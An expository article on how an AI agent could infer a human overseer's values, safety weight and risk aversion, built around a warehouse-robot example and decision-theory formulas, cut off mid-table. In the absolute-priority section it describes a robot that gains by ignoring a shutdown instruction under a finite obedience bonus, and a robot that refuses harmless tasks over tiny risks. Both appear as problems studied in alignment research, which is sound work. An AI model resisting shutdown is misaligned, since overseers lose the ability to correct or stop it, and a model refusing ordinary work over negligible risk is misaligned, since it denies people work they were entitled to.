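# How an AI Learns and Acts on a Human Overseer's Unknown Reward Function, Safety Weight and Risk Aversion

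## What the AI does not know about its overseer

An AI has preference uncertainty when it acts for a person without fully knowing what that person wants. That person is its overseer, who can approve, correct or stop its actions. The AI may predict an action's results very well and still not know how much the overseer minds each possible result, how she weighs safety against output, or how much risk she accepts. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have studied how an AI could learn these things from her answers and behaviour, and what it should do in the meantime.

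*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) illustrates most of the difficulty with a warehouse robot, an arm on wheels that picks items from shelves and places them on conveyors. The floor operator who supervises it manages both throughput and safety, and has no background in robotics. The robot has a proposal, a specific action that it could carry out or put to her. In this case, the proposal is to fetch an item from the top shelf of a loaded rack with a fast, long-reach grasp. This will very probably save time if the rack is sound, but it will probably bring the stack down into the aisle if a shelf bracket is giving way.

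| Result | Chance if the rack is sound | Chance if the rack is hazardous | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples, aisle blocked | 0 | 0.70 | −1000 |
| Item dropped, minor spill | 0 | 0.20 | −700 |
| Normal pick, instability later | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Faster pick, minor misalignment | 0.15 | 0 | +200 |
| Pick 30% faster, no incident | 0.80 | 0 | +500 |

The right-hand column shows the operator's reward function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how good or bad she finds it. The numbers have no unit, and doubling all of them would not change her choices. A normal pick has a value of zero, and in Tong's model so does halting the robot for the round.

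The value of a gamble like this one is its expected value, found by multiplying each result's value by its chance and adding the products. This is the average result over many repetitions at the same odds.

- Sound rack: 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 + 0.05 × 0 = +430
- Hazardous rack: 0.70 × (−1000) + 0.20 × (−700) + 0.10 × 0 = −840

The operator cannot see the bracket from the floor. She puts the chance of a hazardous rack at 30%, so for her the proposal has an expected value of 0.70 × 430 + 0.30 × (−840) = 301 − 252 = +49. This is small but positive, so an operator who goes by averages would let the robot carry on.

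In Tong's story, the robot's depth cameras and force sensors have already revealed the failing bracket, so the robot can know of a danger that she cannot see. That raises problems of its own, but the robot's ignorance of her values matters first. It has the two columns of chances but lacks the column of values.

### Outcomes, values and risk

Suppose the robot has not inspected the rack and shares the operator's 30% estimate, so it does not know what will happen. Combining the two columns of probabilities gives a 56% chance of a clean fast pick, 10.5% of a misaligned one, 6.5% of a normal pick, and 27% of some kind of accident. Better sensors would sharpen these figures, but information from the operator about her preferences would not.

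Not knowing how good each result is to her is a different matter. A second operator might agree about the gains but count accidents twice as heavily, at −2000 and −1400. For her the same proposal averages −203, so she would halt it. The two women differ in safety weight, which is how heavily harm counts against output in the reward function. A much smaller difference would be enough for her to halt it, since making the accidents only a fifth worse than in Tong's table lowers the average to −1.4.

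A third operator might hold exactly the values in the table and still halt the robot, because she will not exchange a certain zero for a 27% chance of an accident, whatever the average. She is risk-averse, meaning that she prefers a sure result to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak compares a dull but stable job, worth 4 on a person's own scale, with a job at a risky start-up whose expected value is 4.01. Two people can agree on every probability and value here and still choose differently, because one gives more weight to what happens if things go badly. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) cites evidence that most people show some risk aversion in most circumstances.

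The second and third operators behave identically in front of this rack, so a robot that saw only the refusal could not tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives an everyday example with two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys the first several cups equally but would give up a guaranteed cup only for a very large potential gain. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two.

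The difference shows up when the proposal changes. If a grasp is certain to scuff the packaging and save ten minutes, the operator's risk aversion doesn't matter because there is no risk, but an operator with a high safety weight may still refuse. A robot that attributed the earlier refusal to the wrong cause would guess wrongly here.

Theorists disagree about whether risk needs an entry of its own. Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, uses only probabilities and values, and requires a rational person to take the option with the highest average on her own scale of value. On that account, someone avoids gambles over money because each further dollar adds less value for her than the last. Buchak argues for a third ingredient, attitude to risk. The coffee drinkers show why one might want it, because the orthodox theory has to give both of them the same kind of value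 scale even though they seem to value coffee quite differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. Tong lists the operator's risk aversion among the things the robot does not know, but the payoff in the model is a plain average, so risk aversion can enter only through the values. Separating values from attitude to risk makes it possible to ask which of them led to a refusal. An overseer type, written θ (theta), is a complete hypothesis about the overseer that includes both a reward function and an attitude to risk.

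### How evidence changes the odds

A robot that starts with several possible types needs a rule for revising their probabilities, such as Bayesian updating. The robot multiplies the earlier probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The revised probabilities are called the posterior.

The operator initially believes there is a 30% chance that the rack is hazardous. The robot goes ahead, and the log records a normal pick. A hazardous rack produces a normal pick 10% of the time, and a sound rack does so 5% of the time. Multiplying these rates by the operator's initial probabilities gives 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 for a hazardous rack and 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 for a sound one, so the probability of a hazard is now 0.030 / 0.065, or about 46%. The probability rises because a sound rack nearly always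 produces a fast pick. A toppled stack would prove the rack hazardous, since a sound rack never produces one.

The same arithmetic works on people:

P(θ | what she did) ∝ P(θ) × P(what she did | θ)

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that it works for the operator in Tong's table or for a stricter one who counts accidents double. It then sees her halt a similar retrieval. If the stricter type would do so 90% of the time and the other 30%, the probability that she is the stricter type rises from 50% to 75%. I made up those two frequencies, and the size of the increase depends on them. An engineer could measure such frequencies for racks, but for people they have to come from a theory of how each type behaves, and a bad theory makes the robot confident in a wrong answer.

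Some human behaviour gives the AI no information about what the human wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a block-building task in which a human wants one of two shapes and the robot does not know which. Her first block is the correct opening move for either shape, so seeing it does not change the probabilities the robot assigns to them.

### From fixed objectives to assistance games

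For most of AI's history, people have defined an objective and the machine has pursued it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the standard model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and objects that people can seldom write their objectives down completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a chessboard. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to keep dumping out the same dirt and cleaning it up again. The warehouse robot can fail in a similar way. If it is programmed with the values in the table and works for the operator who counts accidents double, it will run this retrieval every time, at an average value of −203 to her. Because its objective is fixed, evidence that the numbers are wrong would not change what it does.

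Russell instead proposes three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. By the 1980s the field had accepted that machines are uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, but it mostly kept treating the objective as known, which Russell finds odd.

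Russell accepts that a machine can average over the possible objectives and pursue the average if its uncertainty can never be resolved, but not if more evidence may arrive. The two operators show why. At even odds between +49 and −203, the retrieval averages −77, so a robot that can learn nothing further should leave the item on the shelf and collect zero. A robot that can find out which operator it has will go ahead for one and halt for the other, which averages +24.5. No single fixed objective produces that behaviour. However, the ask cost, meaning the time, delay and attention lost when the AI consults the overseer, is 100 in Tong's example, so asking is not worthwhile for one retrieval. The total gain from asking would exceed the ask cost by the fifth retrieval of the same kind.

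The formal version of Russell's proposal is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced under the name in its title. It has two players, a human and a robot. The game starts with a randomly drawn state of the world and value of θ, which here stands for the parameters of the human's reward function. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the probabilities behind the draw. At each step both observe the state and act, the state changes, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot does not adopt the human's desires as its own, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should want her to have coffee but not want any itself.

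Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If only her own two items counted, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples infers that she strongly prefers them and makes 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while a robot that sees one of each makes 50 of each, worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which loses 0.02 but shows the robot that she is nearly indifferent. An observer who assumed she was only maximizing the value of her own two items would misread her choice.

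Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play its part in an optimal pair of strategies for the game using only the current state and its posterior over θ, without storing the rest of the history.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe the general problem of computing such strategies as intractable. For years researchers solved only toy cases with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the building game Minecraft in which the assistant must work out which of more than 10^400 possible structures the player has in mind. With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the structure from about 71% to 80%. It also saved real players work. Chat assistants are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in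 which people rate responses and training favours the highly rated ones. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this method does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about what a user wants, and that it discourages clarifying questions.

Language adds another difficulty because nobody can list every intention a sentence might express. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a few candidate intentions and score how well each fits the conversation so far. This roughly approximates Bayes' rule, but the approximation is only as good as the candidates the model proposes.

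### Proceeding, asking and deferring

Uncertainty about the overseer matters because the AI has to decide what to do with its proposal. It can proceed, which means carrying out the proposal without consulting her. It can ask, which means pausing to question her about her values or to request her approval. It can defer, which means leaving the decision to her and abiding by it. It can also drop the proposal. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot can decide at once, defer or do nothing. If it defers, the human can let the action go ahead or switch the robot off. This set-up comes from the off-switch game, a simplified assistance game about when a machine has reason to let a human stop it.

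A robot can ask its overseer a question without deferring to the overseer on the decision. For example, it might ask how bad a blocked aisle would be, then decide for itself whether to go ahead. If it instead requests approval and treats a no as final, it is both asking and deferring.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when AI agents check with their users, separates requests for permission from requests for a missing fact. An agent that asks "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you ..." needs a fact, while one that asks "May I permanently delete this file?" may have every fact and still need permission. The distinction is not always easy to make. The three people who labelled the test's scenarios agreed more on whether the agent should act than on which of the four responses (act, ask permission, ask for a fact, refuse) was right.

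The robot can also ask about the overseer's values, for example, "How much delay would you accept to avoid a dropped item?" It can use the answer again at later racks, because the question isn't about a particular rack or retrieval. Approval covers only one proposal, and it depends on what the overseer believes about the world as well as what she wants. If the robot asks permission for the fast grasp without mentioning the bracket, the operator in Tong's table will say yes based on her average of +49. A robot that knew her values and had inspected the bracket could have worked out the −840 itself.

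## Ways to represent safety weights and risk aversion

When a robot sees its operator halt a fast grasp, it can assign probabilities only to explanations it can represent. Each explanation must be a formula that uses the possible outcomes and their probabilities to determine whether she would allow the action. Economists, engineers and philosophers have proposed several such formulas, which differ in which part of the formula accounts for her reluctance.

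The gamble in Tong's warehouse is a convenient test. At the operator's 30% estimate of a hazardous rack, it has a 21% chance of a toppled stack and a 6% chance of a dropped item, for a 27% chance of an accident. Accidents lower the average by 252 points and gains raise it by 301, so the gamble averages +49 for her. From here on, the values count as a riskless scale, meaning they measure how much she minds or welcomes each result when it is certain to happen, not how she feels about chance. On this scale, the 300 points between a toppled stack and a dropped item matter to her exactly as much as the 300 between a misaligned fast pick and a clean one.

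### A multiplier on harms

The simplest formula splits the reward into output and harm and puts a safety weight w on the harm:

reward = output − w × harm

Tong's values correspond to w = 1. For a weight of w, the fast grasp averages 301 − 252w, which reaches zero at w = 301/252, or about 1.19. An operator with a weight of 1.3 values the proposal at −26.6 and halts it. She would give up 1,300 points of output to keep one stack from toppling if it were otherwise certain to topple.

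Adding the two parts is an assumption. Benavoli and colleagues derive such sums from a condition called mutual preferential independence, under which a person's preferences about one part do not depend on the other. If an operator considers a spill a nuisance when the conveyors are idle but a disaster when they are running at full speed, no single multiplier describes her preferences. Someone must also decide what counts as harm. Tong gives zero to a normal pick with instability later. A safety engineer might well call that instability a harm, but a multiplier of 1.3 would leave the zero unchanged.

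### A curved utility function

Economists usually represent risk aversion by bending the scale of value. The method rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the theorem starts from four conditions on a person's preferences between gambles:

- Completeness: she can rank any two gambles, or is indifferent between them.
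- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when both are diluted with the same chance of some third gamble.

If she meets all four, there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ). Her preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

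This theory can represent risk aversion only as a utility curve that flattens as results improve. The standard measure of this curvature is the Arrow-Pratt measure, −u″(x)/u′(x), which is the rate at which the curve's slope falls, divided by the slope itself.

Exponential utility has the same Arrow-Pratt measure everywhere, a single coefficient a:

u(v) = (1 − e^(−av)) / a

An operator with this utility halts the grasp if its expected utility is below zero, which happens when

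0.21e^(1000a) + 0.06e^(700a) + 0.065 + 0.105e^(−200a) + 0.56e^(−500a) > 1.

The two sides are equal at a ≈ 0.000246. At a = 0.0003, the left side is 1.0034, so the certainty equivalent, the sure result she finds as good as the gamble, is −ln(1.0034)/0.0003, or about −11.2. Pratt also found that for small risks, the certainty equivalent is roughly the average minus a/2 times the variance. With a variance of about 381,000, this approximation gives a threshold of 0.000257, which is close to the exact value even though the gamble is not small.

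These coefficients look tiny because of their unit. Raskin and Cochran point out that the Arrow-Pratt coefficient's unit is the reciprocal of the outcomes' unit, so a coefficient of 0.00025 per point means that the worth of an extra point drops by 0.025% with each point gained. It drops by nearly a third over the 1,500 points between a toppled stack and a clean fast pick. If every value in the table were divided by 100, the same operator's coefficient would be 0.025. An engineer who takes a coefficient from a survey about dollars and applies it to points without converting it can't tell how risk-averse the resulting robot will be.

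Exponential utility is convenient partly because an operator who has it makes the same choices regardless of how much reward they have already earned. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, expect most people to behave differently. Given a choice between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing, they expect people to gamble if they have already earned €1,000 in an earlier step, and to take the €50 if they have earned nothing. Their model therefore has a reward function for the task and a separate utility function that converts an episode's total reward into what the person maximises. If the utility function is curved, the best action can depend on how much reward has already been earned. If each action has only one possible result, the curvature doesn't affect which action is best, because an increasing function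 keeps the totals in the same order.

Rabin's calibration theorem, which Buchak reports in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, poses a harder problem for curved utility. It shows that if a flattening utility curve explains a little caution over small stakes, it also implies extreme caution over large ones. Suppose a person would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If the curve explains this, she must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum at all, though hardly anyone is that cautious. The operator with a = 0.0003 has the same problem. Her utility can never rise above 1/a, or 3,333, and a loss of about 2,310 points has a utility of −3,333. She would therefore refuse a coin flip between that loss, little more than two toppled stacks, and any gain. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning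 via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, count this against exponential utility as a model of people.

The Arrow-Pratt measure also has a weakness when used to compare two people's risk aversion. Ross (1981), in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, argued that it is generally too weak for comparisons between risky situations and leaves some standard insurance and finance problems without a clear answer. He proposed a stricter way to rank people by risk aversion.

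### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

The curve of u can bend because of a limited appetite for more or a reluctance to gamble, the same two reasons that separate the coffee drinkers. Dyer and Sarin (1981) showed how to distinguish them in *Relative Risk Aversion*. In their example, someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so this person is risk-averse by the Arrow-Pratt definition. But suppose that going from none to three is worth as much to them as going from three to eight. Then three oranges are halfway in value between none and eight, so the gamble's average value equals the value of three oranges. Their indifference reflects only a diminishing appetite for oranges, with no reluctance to gamble.

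To make this exact, Dyer and Sarin use two functions of the outcome x. The value function v(x) measures strength of preference under certainty, so equal differences in v are equally important changes. The utility function u(x) is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which predicts choices between gambles. Write r for the Arrow-Pratt measure of u, and m for the same measure applied to v, which shows how fast appetite falls off. Then

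r(x) − m(x) = v′(x) × r_v

where r_v is the Arrow-Pratt measure of utility plotted against value instead of against oranges or dollars. Dyer and Sarin call a person relatively risk-averse when r_v is positive. (Elsewhere in economics "relative risk aversion" usually means something else, the Arrow-Pratt measure multiplied by wealth.) A person can even look neutral while feeling strongly about risk. Someone who goes by average dollars, although each extra dollar means less to them than the last, must like risk just enough to cancel the falling appetite.

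In the warehouse, the points already measure strength of preference, so the coefficient of 0.000246 is r_v itself and reflects only attitude to risk. If the table had been in dollars of damage and minutes saved, the same calculation would have mixed attitude to risk with strength of preference. The operator who multiplies harms by 1.3 differs from Tong's in v, because a toppled stack is worse for her even when it is certain. She has no aversion to risk on her own scale.

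Dyer and Sarin review three ways to measure v, each with a drawback. Asking a person about lotteries requires assuming that she has no separate attitude to risk. Asking what she would pay for each improvement gives misleading answers if the value she places on money depends on the rest of the outcome. Asking her to compare differences between outcomes directly gives answers that no observed choice can confirm.

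Some theorists deny that risk attitude is distinct from strength of preference. The economist John Harsanyi argued that preferences between gambles should depend solely on how strongly a person feels about the outcomes, which would make u and v the same function. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* shows that this requires a further condition: how much a person prefers one act to another, given one state of the world, must not depend on what both acts would yield in other states. Dyer and Sarin note that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not guarantee this condition. Buchak reports that many philosophers instead consider utility only a summary of preferences, with no content apart from them. On their view, the two coffee drinkers do not differ unless some other choice distinguishes them. The best evidence that the distinction is real comes from *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude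 and Strength of Preference*, a field study of 253 farmers that measured both quantities in two consecutive years and found them to be distinct.

If safety weight and risk aversion are distinct, a robot can learn them from different people. Dyer and Sarin suggest taking value functions from experts on each aspect of a decision and the attitude to risk from whoever is responsible for the decision. In the warehouse, a safety engineer might judge how bad a blocked aisle is, while the operator sets how much risk to run. Dyer and Sarin also conjecture that a person's relative attitude to risk, within one role, is the same whatever the gamble is about. If so, a robot could learn it from harmless gambles over delays and apply it to accidents. They left this conjecture for others to test, and a robot that relied on it untested could misjudge how much accident risk the person would accept.

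### The average of the worst cases

Engineers and financial analysts often leave the values alone and change how they combine them. The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average result over a fixed worst share of cases. For the worst 30% of the fast grasp, one takes the 21% of toppled stacks, the 6% of dropped items and enough normal picks to make up the remaining 3%:

(0.21 × (−1000) + 0.06 × (−700) + 0.03 × 0) / 0.30 = −840

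The tail average depends heavily on the share of worst cases it covers. It is −1000 for any share up to 21%, −402 for the worst half, and +49 for all cases, where it equals the ordinary average.

Used alone, the tail average ignores good news. If a clean fast pick were worth +5,000, the worst 30% would still average −840. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, therefore include mixtures of the mean and a tail average, which let a person stress risk and still value gains. With a share λ of the weight on the tail, the grasp is worth

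(1 − λ) × 49 + λ × (−840) = 49 − 889λ,

which falls below zero once λ passes 5.5%. At 6% it is −4.3, so a very small concern with the tail is enough to halt the robot.

This mixture belongs to a family called spectral risk measures. Such a measure orders all the cases from best to worst and gives each a weight. The weights average one and never fall as the cases get worse. For the operator who puts 6% on the tail, each case in the worst 30% has a weight of 1.14 and every other case has a weight of 0.94. Cheng and colleagues separate what a person minds from how she treats risk, describing the first with a cost function and the second with a spectral measure.

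Spectral measures in turn belong to the coherent risk measures, which satisfy four axioms. Singh and colleagues state them for costs:

- A plan that never costs more than another is never riskier.
- Adding a sure cost raises the risk by exactly that cost.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two plans together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Exponential utility violates the doubling axiom. For example, the operator with a = 0.0003 refuses the fast grasp but would accept the same gamble at half the stakes, where its certainty equivalent is +9.8.

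According to a theorem that Singh and colleagues cite, anyone who uses a coherent measure acts as if she held a set of probability estimates and always used the one that makes the plan look worst. For the worst-30% average, the set contains every estimate that multiplies no original probability by more than 1/0.3. The worst of these raises the toppled stack from 21% to 70% and the dropped item from 6% to 20%, leaving 10% for normal picks. Tong's table gives the same chances for a hazardous rack, so an operator who looked only at the tail would act as if the bracket were certainly failing. With 6% of her weight on the tail, she acts like someone who uses only plain averages but puts the chance of a hazard at 34.2% instead of 30%.

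In Tong's model, an operator who goes by averages starts to halt the robot when that chance passes about 34%. So the robot may be dealing with a risk-averse operator or with one who is slightly more pessimistic about the rack. Singh and colleagues regard this overlap as an advantage, because people dislike unknown probabilities as well as known risks. They cite the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to bet on the known urn whichever color wins, though no single estimate of the unknown urn supports both preferences. A coherent measure can represent this caution, but a robot using one may not know whether better information about the bracket would change the operator's mind.

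### Three overseers, one veto

The next table shows how much each result contributes, per unit of probability, for four operators facing this gamble. The exponential column lists utilities, and the tail column lists each value multiplied by its weight of 1.14 or 0.94.

| Result | Chance | Plain average | Harms × 1.3 | Exponential, a = 0.0003 | 6% on worst 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | 21% | −1000 | −1300 | −1166 | −1140 |
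| Item dropped | 6% | −700 | −910 | −779 | −798 |
| Normal pick | 6.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster, misaligned | 10.5% | +200 | +200 | +194 | +188 |
| Faster, no incident | 56% | +500 | +500 | +464 | +470 |
| Total | | +49 | −26.6 | −11.2 | −4.3 |

Three of the operators halt the robot, and the log shows the same veto each time. The operator who multiplies harms and the one who gives extra weight to the tail also weigh this gamble in the same way. Every accident falls inside the worst 30% of outcomes and every gain outside it, so weighting the tail multiplies all harms relative to all gains. At the threshold, the ratio of the two weights is 1.19, as before. The two operators would differ if an item were certain to drop. The one who weights the tail would count the drop at its ordinary −700, while the one who multiplies harms would count it at −910. A well-chosen question can use differences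 like this to tell the operators apart.

Tong's model can accommodate two of the three. It averages values by probability, so risk aversion can enter only through the values. This works for exponential utility because the utilities in the table can replace the original values. The payoff stays linear in the probabilities, so the value of an uncertain rack is 70% of the value of a sound one plus 30% of the value of a hazardous one. Tong's results depend on this linearity, which lets the robot's knowledge of the rack and the operator's knowledge of her own values enter as separate factors.

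The tail average breaks the rule. The worst 30% of outcomes average +267 for a sound rack and −1000 for a hazardous one. Weighting those by 70% and 30% gives −113, but the tail average of the actual gamble is −840. The error can reverse a decision. For the operator with 6% of her weight on the tail, a sound rack is worth +420 and a hazardous one −850. A robot that averaged those two values with the same 70% and 30% weights would get +39 and carry on, although she values the proposal at −4.3 and would stop it. The weight she gives a result depends on what else might have happened, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, so no fixed set of values can represent her preferences across all gambles.

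### Weighting the probabilities

Buchak's own theory generalises this idea. An ordinary average can start from the worst result and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. For the fast grasp this gives

−1000 + 0.79 × 300 + 0.73 × 700 + 0.665 × 200 + 0.56 × 300 = +49.

The grasp has a 79% chance of avoiding a toppled stack, for example, and the next-worst result is 300 points better than toppling it. Risk-weighted expected utility, as defined in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, replaces each of these chances P with r(P). The risk function r keeps 0 and 1 unchanged and never decreases as P rises. A person whose r(P) is below P gives less weight to uncertain improvements. With r(P) = P², the grasp is worth −257, and even slight risk aversion, r(P) = P^1.14, puts its value just below zero.

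The operator who watches the tail is a special case. Her r has a slope of 0.94 up to P = 0.7 and 1.14 after that, which reproduces her −4.3. Buchak's theory also allows utility to be curved, so it can represent how much someone wants each outcome separately from how cautious they are about risk.

The usual argument for the extra freedom uses a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. With u as utility, the first preference requires 0.1u($5m) + 0.01u($0) to be greater than 0.11u($1m), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function can satisfy both requirements, but adding a risk function makes the two preferences compatible. For example, if $0,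 $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and r(P) = P², the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.020 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.012. In the second choice, the certain $1 million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.990, so both results match what most people choose. This doesn't settle whether such preferences are rational, which is disputed.

Probability weighting makes a person's choices depend on how she groups them. If the operator who puts 6% on the tail considers two fast grasps from unrelated racks as one package, the worst 30% of combined results averages −927 against a mean of +98. The package is worth about +37 to her, so she accepts it even though she would refuse either grasp alone. The operator with exponential utility values the pair at −22.4, exactly twice her figure for one. *Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma, 2019) uses this grouping effect to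 object to Buchak's theory. If rational people judge extended courses of action, as many theorists assume, the theory recommends approximately what expected utility does. If they judge choices one at a time, or frame them as they please, it no longer captures a steady disposition towards risk. A robot that models its overseer with probability weighting would have to know whether she is thinking about a single retrieval or the whole shift.

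Prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, also weights probabilities, but it aims to describe how people choose, whether or not they choose well. It measures results as gains or losses from a reference point and gives losses more weight. If we leave out the theory's other features, take a normal pick as the reference point and multiply losses by 1.3, the warehouse gamble is again worth −26.6. Suppose instead that the operator has got used to clean fast picks and treats +500 as normal. Halting becomes a loss of 500, and the grasp an average loss of 451. Multiplying by 1.3 gives −650 for halting and −586 for the grasp, so she lets the robot go ahead, although only her reference point has changed. *On Risk and Rationality* (2014) accepts that rational decision theory may distinguish gains from losses, but argues that many ways of setting the reference point are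 not rational. The wording of a robot's own request might move the operator's reference point and so change her answer.

### Absolute priority for safety

In every formula so far, enough output can outweigh any harm. An operator who uses Tong's values is indifferent between a normal pick and a gamble with a one-third chance of a toppled stack and a two-thirds chance of a clean fast pick. A heavier safety weight lowers the tolerable chance of toppling, but never to zero. The continuity axiom guarantees this, so someone who thinks that no amount of throughput justifies any risk of an accident has to reject that axiom.

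Benavoli and colleagues make the same point using the problem of getting an AI to obey an instruction to shut down. The obvious method is to add a fixed bonus for obeying, but any finite bonus fails when there are enough tasks left to do. Suppose the bonus is 1,000 points and each retrieval from a sound rack is worth 430. Obeying is worth more than two further retrievals, but three are worth 1,290, so a robot with three left does better by ignoring the instruction. With an infinite bonus, the robot could no longer tell a useful obedient action from a useless one, because infinity plus 430 is no greater than infinity plus 5.

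Benavoli and colleagues' solution is a lexicographic utility, which gives each option a list of numbers and ranks the lists the way a dictionary orders words. The robot compares the first numbers, and looks at the second only if the first are equal. If obedience comes first and output second, no number of retrievals can outweigh disobedience, and the robot still picks the most productive of the obedient options. They prove that this satisfies their requirements for shutdown however many tasks accumulate.

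The method works much less well for harms that are a matter of chance. If the first number is the probability of an accident, the fast grasp ranks below halting at 27%, and it would still rank below halting at one in a million. Since almost any movement of a loaded arm carries some risk, the robot would hardly ever move. Benavoli and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot that puts "do not kill" first might refuse to drive out for coffee because driving always carries some chance of killing someone. They consider shutdown more tractable because the instruction is relatively clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. An engineer could fix the accident rule by ignoring probabilities below some limit, but choosing the limit means deciding how much risk the output is worth.

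## Learning the overseer's attitudes by asking questions

An engineer can learn how much risk the output is worth to the operator by asking her. Economists have a handful of standard questions for this. In each, she compares two options, and the engineer infers the values, or the attitude to risk, that would explain her choice. A useful set of questions should distinguish between the three operators who refuse the fast grasp for different reasons. We can call them the harm-weigher (who multiplies harms by 1.3), the exponential operator (whose coefficient is 0.0003) and the tail-watcher (who puts 6% of her weight on the worst 30% of cases).

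### The standard questions

The standard gamble uses the best and worst results on the list, here a clean fast pick and a toppled stack. The engineer offers the operator a choice between a normal pick for certain and a gamble between those two results, and varies the chances until she is indifferent. If that happens at a 70% chance of the clean pick, a normal pick has a utility of 0.70 for her, on a scale from 0 for the toppled stack to 1 for the clean pick. Repeating the question for a dropped item and a misaligned pick places them on the same scale. Someone who holds Tong's values and judges gambles by their average value would answer 66.7% for the normal pick, 20% for the dropped item and 80% for the misaligned one.

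The calculation assumes expected utility, so it can be badly wrong for someone who weights probabilities. An operator with the same values and Buchak's risk function r(P) = P² would accept the gamble only if the chance of a clean pick were at least 81.6%. An engineer who assumed expected utility would conclude from that figure that a toppled stack is worth −2,225 to the operator, when it is worth −1,000. The robot would then sacrifice far too much output to prevent a collapse that was otherwise certain.

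A certainty-equivalent question keeps the gamble fixed and varies the sure result. For a coin flip between a clean fast pick (+500) and a normal pick (0), an operator who goes by averages would accept no less than a sure 250. The exponential operator would accept as little as 241, and the tail-watcher 235. The harm-weigher also requires 250, because this gamble contains no harm for her to multiply.

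Both of these questions require the operator to name a number, whereas a list of paired lotteries only requires them to choose one lottery from each pair. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave such a list to 212 students and business-school faculty. In each of its ten pairs, the safe lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60 and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was 10% in the first pair and rose by ten percentage points with each pair, reaching 100% in the tenth. The safe lottery has the higher average payoff in the first four pairs and the risky one does in the rest, so a person who considers only average payoffs makes four safe choices and then switches, while a more risk-averse person switches later.

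Holt and Laury converted the switching point into a number, r, using the utility function x^(1−r)/(1−r), where r is zero for someone who goes by average dollars and rises with risk aversion. At r = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of the money. For someone with this r, the safe lottery in the sixth pair is worth 0.6√2.00 + 0.4√1.60 = 1.35 and the risky one 0.6√3.85 + 0.4√0.10 = 1.30, so she chooses the safe one. In the seventh pair, the values are 1.37 and 1.47, so she switches to the risky one. Six safe choices are consistent with any r between 0.41 and 0.68.

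| Safe choices | Implied r | A few dollars, paid | 20 times as much, imaginary | 20 times as much, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
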